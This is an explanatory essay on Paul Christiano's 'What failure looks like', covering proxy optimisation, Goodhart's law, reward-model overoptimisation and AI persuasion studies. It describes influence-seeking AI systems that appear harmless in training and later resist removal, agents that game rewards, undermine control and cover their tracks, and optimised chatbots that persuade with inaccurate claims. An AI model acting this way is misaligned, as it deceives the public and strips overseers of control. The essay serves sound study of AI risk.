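# Measurable proxies and human understanding in the "going out with a whimper" story of AI failure

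## The 2019 story of a slow AI failure

*What failure looks like*, a short essay by Paul Christiano, describes one of the best-known scenarios in which advanced artificial intelligence (AI) leads to catastrophe. The failure is slow and does not require a rebellion or a single disaster. AI systems get steadily better at achieving whatever people can measure, and people hand more and more of society's decisions to them. The things that people care about but cannot easily measure are lost, and eventually nobody can control society's direction. Christiano posted the essay on 17 March 2019 to LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and to its companion site for researchers, the AI Alignment Forum.

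Christiano helped build the methods he worries about. As an early researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, he developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. According to his biography in the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026*, he was later technical director of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body for evaluating AI, and now runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded.

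Christiano wrote *What failure looks like* to counter the stereotype of "a powerful, malicious AI system that takes its creators by surprise" and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. A later review beneath the essay on LessWrong associates that picture with followers of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. They had long imagined a single AI system improving itself to superhuman ability in a world otherwise much like today's. Christiano thought failure would probably look different. He described a society that AI has already changed, with many systems doing ordinary work in companies, police forces and governments. He did not claim that any of the worries in the essay were new. The sudden picture was still common six years later, when Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI risk scenarios usually portray a fairly sudden loss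 of human control.

The essay has two parts. Part I, "going out with a whimper", describes the slow failure. AI systems pursue the measurable goals that people give them, and the harm comes from the difference between those goals and what people wanted.

Part II, "going out with a bang", describes a fast failure caused by the systems' goals. Training a modern AI system is in effect a search through a vast number of possible ways of behaving that keeps the ones that score well. Some of the resulting systems may seek influence. Such a system would also score well, because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence, so the score cannot distinguish it from a system with the goals its makers intended. At first, influence-seeking systems make themselves useful and look harmless. Their incentives change once society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many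 systems failed together. A shock, perhaps a war or a serious cyberattack, then sets off a cascade of failures, and afterwards people cannot get rid of the systems that remain.

The slow and fast failure stories overlap. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano sees no clear boundary between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that was never pursuing the proxy, and he thinks the fast failure could start in the world of the slow one. He also allows for a quiet version of the fast failure (Part II), in which military leaders issue an order one day and nothing happens.

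### Intent alignment

Both parts describe what Christiano expects if people fail to solve a problem he calls intent alignment. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), where he simply called it alignment, he defined an AI system as aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. His model is a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction or overlook a side effect and still count as aligned, because the term describes motives, not knowledge or skill. In Christiano's example, a helper who mistakenly buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned. An aligned helper would also try to find out which fruit the person prefers, and would ask when the question seemed worth the interruption.

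That willingness to find out is why the definition matters for the slow failure. Suppose a police force uses an AI system that suppresses complaints because a low number of complaints counts as success. If the system is only trying to lower the number, it has no reason to stop when somebody explains the mistake. An aligned system could adopt the same policy through ignorance, but it would have a reason to stop after the explanation, because it would be trying to do what the public wanted.

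Christiano concedes in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* that his definition of alignment is extremely imprecise. It is unclear how to apply a word like "trying" to a machine, and he finds "what the person wants" even harder.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is something measurable that people pursue in place of what they care about, such as reported crime in place of crime, or wealth on paper in place of real control over resources. The problem with proxies is much older than machine learning and is usually called Goodhart's law. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) traces the idea to Donald Campbell and Charles Goodhart, who reached it independently. Campbell, a social scientist who seems to have been first, saw that metrics distort behaviour and lead the people being measured to exploit them. Goodhart, an economist, saw that an inference about a system can break down when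 its rules change. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

This can happen without anyone cheating. In one of Manheim's examples, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but among the very tallest people, the best players are unlikely to be the tallest, so a coach who selects hard on height alone gets less skill than the correlation suggests. Students who sit near the front of a class tend to get better grades. If a teacher moves the weakest students to the front, that relationship will probably disappear, and if the teacher then awards part of the grade for sitting there, the grades become a worse measure of learning. Some goals are also hard to measure because people haven't settled what they are. Schools are supposed to prepare students for jobs, feed their curiosity and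 make them informed citizens, and these aims can conflict.

Manheim's remedies include using a metric as a minimum standard or a limited incentive instead of maximising it, since too much pressure is often what makes a metric fail. Christiano expects the slow failure he describes to happen when that pressure becomes enormous.

### The eight steps

Part I of *What failure looks like* is continuous prose, but its argument comes apart into eight steps.

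1. Easy-to-measure goals are easier to pursue. Success at them shows soon and cheaply, so people can try many strategies and keep what works. A campaigner can learn by experiment how to win a vote, but not how to help the voter choose well.

2. Machine learning widens the gap. It allows people to try a huge number of strategies and to search enormous spaces of possible actions, and this power goes to goals that come with a score. Institutions already lean towards what they can count, so the technology strengthens an old habit.

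3. Society delegates through proxies. People want the new power to serve what they care about, so they construct measures of it and set AI systems to raise those measures. Today, Christiano thinks, human thought and talk about the future do a lot to steer society. They lose ground to forms of reasoning that trial and error has sharpened.

4. The proxies come apart from what people want. For a time the actions that raise the measure are mostly the ones that serve the purpose behind it. A stronger search turns up actions that raise the measure and do nothing for the purpose, or damage it.

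5. People repair the proxies for a while. They recognise the problem, improve the measure, and add particular restrictions against manipulation and abuse.

6. Repair becomes too hard for human reasoning. As the whole system grows more complex, people can no longer work out the fix for themselves, so they leave the repair to trial and error as well. That process needs a score of its own, and so it also pursues something easy to measure, though possibly over a longer period. Large attempts at reform eventually meet the combined opposition of millions of systems that are optimising for simple goals.

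7. There is no agreed moment of alarm. Many ordinary people have a vague sense that something has gone wrong, but their pushes for reform are badly aimed. Intellectual elites are honestly unsure whether things are going well or badly, because people really are getting richer for a while and the damage looks much like familiar corporate lobbying. A state that brakes hard soon falls behind the others, economically and militarily.

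8. People lose their influence over the future. Their hold on the levers of power weakens by degrees, until current human values are one force among many and not an especially strong one. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared such a position to having delegated all the work to 100 billion employees. Whoever has done that has no other options left, and the employees could stop any attempt to undo the change.

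Christiano illustrates step 4 with four cases. Corporations are supposed to deliver value to consumers, as measured by profit, but eventually they make their profits mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Investors in these increasingly profitable corporations sometimes try to use their money to affect the world, but they end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. Police forces reduce complaints and raise people's reported sense of security, but eventually they do so by hiding their own failures, discouraging complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens. Lawmakers may optimise legislation to look as if it addresses real problems, and eventually this leads to laws that weaken people's ability to perceive problems, along with increasingly convincing narratives about where the world is heading.

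The corporate case is the closest to Goodhart's law as economists and managers know it. Profit is money in an account, and firms find bad ways to earn it. The measures for the investors, the police and the legislators consist wholly or partly of what people believe, such as that their money did some good, that the streets are safe, or that the government is dealing with problems. One effective way to raise such a measure is to manipulate the people who hold the beliefs. This also makes them less able to notice the fault and start the repairs of step 5, which is a large part of why Christiano expects no clear alarm at step 7.

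Much of the list is familiar from any large bureaucracy, even without AI. Firms lobby, agencies make their statistics look better, and people complain and patch the rules. The story differs from ordinary institutional failure at step 6. If people can keep repairing their measures, perhaps with the help of AI, then the argument stops at step 5 and describes ordinary politics happening faster. Yet Christiano gives step 6 only a few lines and no worked example. Readers complained early on that the essay had too little concrete detail, as the LessWrong review below *What failure looks like* acknowledges, and that complaint is fairest for step 6.

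### What the story assumes

Christiano was describing what failure would look like if it happened, but he did not think it was the most likely outcome. In replies to readers of the essay, he said his median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. The failures he had in mind were near misses, in which developers try to make their systems safe and prevent the most overt harms, such as systems killing people or tampering with the sensors that monitor them, but never close the deeper gap between what is measured and what the measure is for.

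Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, doubted in the same exchange that the world could stay in such a middle state. He argued that people with fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to build better aligned AI, while people who could no longer reverse their mistakes would go on to lose nearly all control. Christiano had already granted that the period he described might look quite brief to an onlooker. He said it deserved attention because it included the last moments when anyone could still have changed the outcome.

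The story also requires AI to be widely used before things go wrong, which depends on the speed of "takeoff", the climb from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. A very fast takeoff leaves companies and governments little time to adopt AI, and in *What failure looks like* Christiano says that if takeoff is fast enough, his expectations move back towards the caricature he was arguing against. He thought the basic problems would be the same in that case, but would occur inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. He would still have found a takeoff of several years frightening.

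His view of the pace has since changed considerably. In September 2026 he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board, and in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) he wrote that AI could fully automate AI research in anywhere from several months to several years. He thought the following six months might then bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

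By November, Christiano was telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel of a risk over the next year that was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month, he described AI going from relatively moderate effects to superhuman ability in just a few months (reported in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He also said there that an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

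These numbers depend on different conditions, and Christiano says his September figures express subjective beliefs and don't come from a precise or stable model. But they all concern losing control to AI systems on a short timescale, which is much closer to Part II than to Part I. If he is right about the pace, there may not be time for the years of patching and public argument in steps 5 to 7. Proxies would still be a danger, because developers now train AI agents to maximize reward. Christiano warns in his statement that this could lead the agents to undermine human control, seek power and cover their tracks in pursuit of goals that only correlate with the reward.

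## Why trial and error favours goals that are easy to measure

The slow-failure story begins with the claim that people can search effectively for anything they can score quickly and easily. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano gives the example of a campaigner persuading a voter called Bob to vote for a candidate called Alice. The campaigner can try different ways of persuading Bob and see which work, or build a model that predicts what Bob will do, run many possible messages through it, and send him only the most promising one. Neither method requires knowing why a message works. The campaigner only has to find out whether Bob now supports Alice, and Bob can answer that in a moment.

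Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is different, because it depends on whether her victory would help create the kind of society he wants. Nobody can measure that in time to learn from it. Her policies may take ten years to show their effects, and by then other events will have affected society too. The country can't elect both Alice and her opponent and compare the results. Bob may not know what kind of society he wants until he has thought about it for longer. Christiano concludes that anyone who wants to help Bob has to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well. They can still learn from data, but they need some understanding to know what a new piece of data should change.

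Christiano lists five pairs of goals that differ in this way and credits Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, with sharpening the first. The reasons in the last column, which are not Christiano's, show how varied the obstacles are.

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure | Why a quick score is hard to get |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them work out what is true | Whoever keeps the score would have to know the truth already |
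| Reducing their feeling of uncertainty | Increasing their knowledge of the world | Well-informed people and merely confident people both report feeling sure |
| Improving their reported life satisfaction | Helping them live a good life | People disagree about what a good life is, and revise their view of their own |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime | Police records miss unreported crimes, and a prevented crime leaves no record |
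| Increasing their wealth on paper | Increasing their effective control over resources | Owners learn how much control they have only when they try to use it |

The line between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure is not sharp. An exam measures knowledge fairly well, and a survey of victims finds crimes that police records miss. But exams and surveys cost money and take time, which limits how much trial and error is possible. A campaign that tests each message on a hundred people in a day can test thousands of messages before an election, while someone who judges governments by their results gets one observation per term.

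### What more search does to a proxy

People who can't score a goal directly usually score a proxy for it. The effect of searching harder for a high proxy score depends on how the proxy differs from the goal, and a simple calculation gives a baseline. Suppose each option has a true value V, but people see only a score U = V + X, where X is an error. V and X are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. People draw n options at random and choose the one with the highest score.

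Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this case. On average, the true value of an option with score u is

u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The two variances are equal here, so the chosen option's true value averages half its score. With 10 options, the expected score is about 2.2 and the expected true value about 1.1. With 1,000 options they are about 4.6 and 2.3, and with a million, about 6.9 and 3.4.

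The gap between the score and the true value triples from 1.1 to 3.4, so anyone who treats the score as the true value makes a larger and larger mistake. Yet the true value keeps rising, so a proxy can diverge from its goal without anything getting worse. Searching many options with a bad measure can even beat searching a few with a good one. Someone who could see V perfectly but had time to examine only 10 options would expect about 1.5, less than the 2.3 expected from using the noisy score on 1,000 options. That is a good reason to use proxies, and it helps explain why a sensible society would delegate through them.

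Christiano's story requires a decline in what people care about, rather than a disappointing improvement, because its corporations end up making their money through extortion and theft. Theorists have found at least two conditions under which more search stops helping or does harm.

One of them concerns rare, very large errors. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. (Formally, the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential.) In the example above, an option that scores 10 is most likely a very good option with an equally large error in its favour if errors follow a bell curve, but an ordinary option with one enormous error if they are heavy-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that demanding higher and higher scores can make the expected true value of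 the options that pass fall back to the average of all options, which is no better than picking at random. This happens if the error is independent of the true value and its tail is heavy enough compared with that of the true value. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead rises without bound.

In a crude version that can be worked out by hand, the bell curves stay the same, but one option in 10,000 is an exploit, which scores 20 whatever its true value. The search picks an exploit whenever it finds one, and exploits have an average true value of zero.

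| Options tried | Expected true value without exploits | Expected true value with exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.0 |

People who try ten or a hundred options would hardly notice the exploits and would have good reason to trust the score, but they would learn nothing about what happens when someone tries a million.

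Kwa and colleagues also examined a common safeguard. Developers who train a language model to earn a high score often penalise it for moving too far from the model they started with. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is small when two models give nearly the same outputs with nearly the same probabilities. With heavy-tailed errors, this penalty can fail completely. A model can behave normally almost all the time but occasionally produce an output with a hugely inflated score, which makes its average score enormous while barely increasing the KL divergence. When the researchers tested two open reward models, which score answers in place of a human judge, the scores looked light-tailed, which is reassuring about those models. But they warn that future sources of reward may be different, and that error and true value are probably not independent in practice.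 Independence matters a great deal for Christiano's examples, because an action that inflates the score can also reduce true value, as when suppressing complaints raises the police's score and harms the public.

The other condition is that the proxy leaves something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a content recommendation service with four aims: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, diversity of content, and the well-being of the community. All four draw on limited attention and space, so in the model the squares of the four amounts can add up to no more than 100. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement with some effort, so their proxy includes only those two.

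Suppose the service starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four amounts are 5, and then falls. If no amount can go below zero, the system ends with about 7 units each of revenue and engagement, no diversity or well-being, and a total of about 14. The proxy score, which counts only revenue and engagement, has risen from 2 to about 14, but the service is worse than it was at the start.

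This proxy contains no random error. The harm comes from competition, since any attention given to revenue must be taken from something else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version. If limits on resources prevent gains in one attribute from offsetting losses in another indefinitely, and the omitted attributes can fall far enough, then optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level. They also show that people can avoid this, at least in theory, by updating the proxy at regular intervals as the situation changes. The theorem therefore supports Christiano's claim about proxies only where people fail to keep them up to date.

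Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a stronger result under stronger assumptions in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study an agent that understands its environment and pursues a fixed objective based on outcomes. They assume that almost all possible outcomes are nearly worthless to people, so the present world is unusually good. A highly capable agent will then cause a catastrophe unless its objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. An incapable agent with the same objective is safe, much as an untrained robot just falls over. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives results that are both safe and valuable. True value therefore rises and then falls as capability increases, as it does with search in the exploit example, but the proof again depends on an objective that nobody revises.

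### Overoptimisation in language models

Reward models gave researchers a way to measure this rise and fall. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then use its score to choose among another model's answers or to train that model. In 2022 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know how far they could optimise for such a score before the answers got worse. Human judgements were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of correctness instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, then searched for answers that the proxies scored highly.

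The true score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. When the search took the form of picking the best of n answers, the gain in true score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The number α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly overoptimisation eats into the gain. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. The researchers chose this curve after looking at searches of up to 1,000 answers, and then used it to predict a search among 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks. As they point out, independent bell-curve errors can't make the true score fall, so their proxies must have had some worse fault.

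In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how the amount of feedback limits the gain from optimising a proxy. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. This relation fitted the results very closely in tests with up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that optimising a reward model resembles the simple task of picking the best of many draws from a bell curve using only noisy comparisons.

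The formula limits how far search can replace judgement. Once K exceeds log M, further search brings no gain and may do harm. More feedback raises the maximum gain, but very slowly. Doubling it requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power.

Both teams had an advantage that people pursuing hard-to-measure goals lack. Their "truth" was another model, which they could consult at any time, so they could see where its score peaked and stop there. Someone who sees only the proxy score sees it rise both before and after that point.

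### Persuasion as a test

Researchers have also run large experiments on the first of Christiano's pairs, persuading someone versus helping them find out what is true. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup very close to the Bob example. In three experiments, almost 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with language models set up to persuade them. The researchers used more than 56,000 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot then generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most.

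This selection made open models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive, enough for a small model to match a much larger commercial one. It also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. After OpenAI retrained GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025, the model was 3.5 points more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 points lower. The experimenters found that models persuaded mainly by filling a conversation with checkable claims.

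The loss of accuracy seems to have been a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. The score measured only changes of opinion, and accuracy fell because nobody was selecting for it, much as diversity and well-being fall in the recommendation example.

The same experiments also provide evidence against the more alarming reading. About four-fifths of the claims were accurate overall. Selecting among replies made commercial models only 0.6 points more persuasive on average. Information about the individual participant added less than a point, so a detailed model of Bob helped little. However, a search among 12 or 20 replies is tiny by Christiano's standards, and the calculation above suggests that its gains would be modest.

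By 2026 the models were more persuasive than the best human persuaders the researchers could recruit. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate test with real money, an AI system increased charity donations, relative to a neutral conversation, by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did. The AI's advantage came from the amount of text it could produce. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

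The researchers also asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate, and the feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. This illustrates Christiano's second pair, the feeling of knowledge and actual knowledge.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found something similar when they had models argue for or against conspiracy theories. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and participants rated the model promoting the theory as more informative. But a simple restriction on the proxy, an instruction to give only accurate information, greatly weakened the misleading arguments, and later corrections undid their effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency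 for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that openness also helped. When people saw the chatbot's persuasive purpose and exact instructions before the conversation, it persuaded them less on all 60 policy issues tested.

The strongest evidence against the persuasion part of the story concerns how persuasion holds up over time and in ordinary use. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, though it was still detectable, unlike the human persuaders' effect. Opinion at the end of a chat is only a proxy for a vote, and a campaigner who wants votes next spring cares about the effect that remains by then.

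Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion outside a survey setting. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

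That result counts heavily against the idea that today's chatbots can quietly change what people think. It counts less against Christiano's mechanism, because the researchers told the chatbot what to argue and did not tune it over many rounds based on whether opinions moved. A company with millions of users could do that, but nobody has shown that it would work. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the technology.

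Persuasion may also be a less sinister example than it first appears. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. If Bob hears 30 accurate facts about Alice's policies, the campaigner may have helped him decide as well as persuaded him. The two goals overlap as long as the claims are true and fairly selected, but the experiments show that a search for persuasiveness does nothing to keep the claims true or the selection fair.

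### Why AI, and why measurability?

People have long lived with flawed proxies, and a reader asked Christiano why AI should make them worse. He replied that machine learning is itself largely trial and error. The exploit example shows why the amount of searching could matter so much. A sales team that tries ten scripts will probably never find the one in 10,000 that works by cheating the customer, and if it does, somebody on the team may refuse to read it out. An automated search over a million scripts will find such a script and will not reject it for cheating. Long experience with weak search is therefore poor evidence about strong search. This argument assumes that the measures have damaging faults. Where the errors are mild and independent, stronger search brings more of what people want.

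AI could also make hard-to-measure goals easier to pursue, for instance by helping people to reason. Christiano granted that favouring what is easy to measure is "not a general or necessary feature of AI", and said he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong. Much of what language models can do comes from imitating human writing, including careful thought about questions whose answers nobody can score. Marklund and colleagues exclude imitation training from their theorem because it evaluates actions directly, not by their outcomes. But they also explain that developers won't stop at imitation, because scoring outcomes lets a designer reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. Developers have to rely more on such scores as they ask AI to do more things that people don't yet know how to do.

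Someone could also accept that AI will advance unevenly but question why measurability should be the difference that matters. Machine learning has also had trouble learning from small amounts of data and telling causes from correlations. For example, a country's economic output is easy enough to measure, but the official figures amount to a few hundred numbers, far too few to train a large model. Any of these weaknesses could be the basis for a story of civilisational failure, and it isn't obvious that Christiano's story deserves special attention.

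Christiano counts a goal as easy to measure only if people can measure it easily over short periods, so that they can try many strategies. An economic policy takes years to work and a country can try only a few, so economic output fails that test even though statisticians publish it every quarter. Much of the problem of scarce data is therefore part of the problem of hard-to-measure goals.

The other weaknesses also tend to produce visible failures. A model that mistakes correlation for cause will make wrong predictions, and developers can use those failures as a score and train the weakness away. They can't do this when a task has no clear score, so weakness at such tasks is the most likely to remain, unless skill at tasks with clear scores carries over to them. Tadepalli calls whether it does the critical question today, and treats persuasion as a rare case in which one can check. On this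 view, the lack of a persuasive effect outside the laboratory makes mass manipulation by AI look less likely. But it also suggests that progress on what researchers can score in a 15-minute conversation does not readily carry over to what they can't score, and Christiano expected machine learning to widen that gap.

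## Three kinds of human understanding in the story

Christiano says that when people can't measure how well they are meeting a goal, they have to understand what they are doing. Later in his story, people lose the ability to repair their measures and then the ability to tell whether things are going well. These abilities depend on understanding different things. For example, a mechanic who knows why brakes stop a car may not know how the braking software in a new model works, and she could know both without knowing whether road deaths are falling.

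Part I of *What failure looks like* relies on three kinds of understanding. This division is an interpretation, since Christiano doesn't list or name them. He uses the verb "understand" only twice in Part I, in neighbouring sentences, both times about means. His phrases about human reasoning and about perceiving problems imply the other two kinds.

| Kind of understanding | What people know | Christiano's words | Steps that depend on it |
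|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of means | Why an action should bring about the result they want | People must "understand what we are doing and why it will yield good outcomes" | 1 to 3 (pursuing goals and delegating them) |
| Understanding of the system | How the machinery that pursues the proxies works, well enough to correct it | Repair becomes "too challenging for human reasoning to solve directly" | 5 and 6 (repairing the proxies) |
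| Understanding of outcomes | Whether things are in fact going well | Legislation succeeds by "undermining our ability to actually perceive problems" | 4 in part, and 7 (no agreed moment of alarm) |

Christiano connects understanding with control most directly in Part II, where he writes that avoiding end-to-end optimisation may help people understand the reasoning that emerges and therefore control it. End-to-end optimisation means training a whole system on its final results, without building it from parts that people have designed.

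### The police example

Real police forces rely on numbers similar to the complaints, reported crime and reported sense of security in Christiano's examples. *Measuring Performance in a Modern Police Organization* (Sparrow, 2015) lists reported crime, the share of cases that police clear up, response times, and counts of arrests, citations and searches. Response times and arrest counts show that officers arrive quickly and work hard, but not that anyone is safer. Only a few departments regularly survey citizens about their satisfaction.

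A police force that wants to prevent burglary needs understanding of means, which here is knowing why extra patrols, better street lighting or drug treatment should reduce burglaries. It can run trials, but somebody has to interpret them. If burglaries fall on a street with new lights, the burglars may have given up or moved two streets away, and the figures for that street would look the same either way.

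Understanding of the system becomes important once the force hands its decisions to AI. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, a close reading of Part I, imagines an AI police service that tries to minimise the number of complaints before the end of the day. The service might give better protection to people who don't complain. It would not run a long advertising campaign to persuade the public that complaining is useless, because the benefit would come too late to count. To repair the service, someone would have to discover the preferential protection and then work out what the service would do instead once a new rule prohibited it, and knowing a great deal about burglary could be insufficient for either task.

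People disagree about how difficult that would be. Clarke pointed out that people can see into human institutions to some extent, which is one reason officers who tamper with crime figures risk getting caught. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied beneath the post that machine-learning systems are much easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing individual officers with AI needn't make a police force more opaque. He agreed that replacing a whole institution with a single AI system probably would. Another commenter thought that replacing even one person could have that effect. A reader can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, and can check the answer with other editors, but has no comparable way to question Facebook's algorithm. Clarke added that institutions made of AI systems might not resemble human ones at all. People start at the bottom and rise as they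 learn and earn trust, whereas an AI chief executive could copy itself to do the intern's job.

Understanding of outcomes means knowing whether the city is safer. When the police are under pressure to lower both complaints and reported crime, people need other evidence. The murder rate is useful because somebody almost always notices and reports a murder. *Record Low Crime Rates Are Real*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses it to check other US crime figures. Murder has fallen about as fast as other crimes, so the fall in those crimes is probably real too. The national victim survey, which asks people about crimes against them, shows a smaller fall in the last few years than the FBI's statistics do, but it also shows that crime is close to a record low.

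In *The Crime Numbers Game* (2012), Eterno and Silverman made a similar check in New York, comparing the serious crimes in the city's headline figures with similar minor crimes. Felony burglary had fallen by 41%, but misdemeanour trespass had risen by 70.7%. Felony assault had fallen by 42% and misdemeanour assault by only 9%. Similar crimes should rise and fall roughly together, so they took the differences as a sign of manipulation and looked for more evidence in hospital records. Knowing what to check was not enough, because the police held the figures for minor crimes and the public could not see them until the *New York Times* sued for them in 2010.

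### How each kind can fail alone

People can understand an outcome well while understanding little about the means that produced it. A patient can tell that a drug has cured her without knowing how it works, and criminologists are in a similar position with the recent fall in American murders. The murder rate fell by 18.5% in 2025, to 4.1 per 100,000 people, which ties the lowest rate since national estimates began, according to Axios' *Alcohol, AI and aging* (2026). Nobody is sure why, though people are drinking less, taking fewer illegal drugs and buying fewer guns than they did during the pandemic, and daily routines have returned. The Council on Criminal Justice, a US research organisation, asked a range of researchers and practitioners, who broadly agreed that no single explanation accounts for the decline.

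Understanding of outcomes can also fail when the other kinds are fairly sound. An engineer may know every part of a system and still misjudge its effects. CompStat, the management system behind New York's figures, is not hard to understand. It tracks crime and police activity, and the numbers influence officers' pay and promotion. But the political scientist Laurel Eckhouse found that US cities using CompStat each made at least 3,500 additional minor arrests a year and manipulated their data substantially, while serious crime was no lower. This is an association, so the cities may have differed in other ways. In her model, these results could occur even if officers want to serve the public, because monitoring draws their effort towards whatever their superiors count.

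Researchers see only the altered data, so Eckhouse used a peculiarity of police records to detect the manipulation. Departments can reclassify a reported rape as "unfounded", meaning that no crime took place, but they can't do this with other violent crimes. An unusual number of unfounded rapes can therefore reveal manipulation that doesn't show in the totals. Understanding how the records worked helped her recover some understanding of outcomes.

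People could fail to understand the system while still having the other two kinds of understanding. For example, a police commissioner might see that burglary is rising and know that better lighting would reduce it, but be unable to find out why the planning software keeps allocating the money elsewhere.

The patient's case is too reassuring because her cure came quickly. If she takes a pill for twenty years to prevent a heart attack and never has one, she can't tell whether the pill helped. Her doctor has to rely on trials in other people and on knowledge of how the drug works. When a goal is hard to measure, understanding the means partly substitutes for seeing the outcome, so losing both, as people do in Christiano's story, is much worse than losing either one.

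### Whose understanding is missing

Richard Ngo, another researcher on AI risk, challenged this part of the story in an exchange with Christiano that began in January 2021. He asked whether the AI systems in Part I were supposed to have a detailed understanding of the world, as those in Part II do. Christiano said yes. Ngo argued that this undermined the core of the argument, because hard-to-measure goals are supposed to require understanding instead of trial and error, and these systems have that understanding. Developers would train them to reason well on tasks with quick feedback, and the systems would then apply that skill to tasks with slow feedback. People do something similar when they start an unfamiliar job. They learn sophisticated ideas from a few spoken instructions and pursue those rather than just whatever is easiest to count.

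Christiano agreed that the systems would know what they were doing. "It's only us who are operating by trial and error," he replied. People don't understand what goes on inside a system, so they choose one by looking at its results, and in doing so they also choose what it will do. This works well enough for some goals, but he saw no plausible way to do it for others.

Suppose a police force tests a hundred AI systems and keeps the one that results in the fewest complaints. All hundred may understand crime better than any criminologist. Some use that knowledge to prevent crime, and others use it to work out which residents will give up complaining after one unanswered call. If discouraging residents lowers complaints further than preventing crime does, the force will keep a system that discourages residents. The systems' greater understanding doesn't protect anyone here, because a system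 has to know the residents well to discourage them efficiently.

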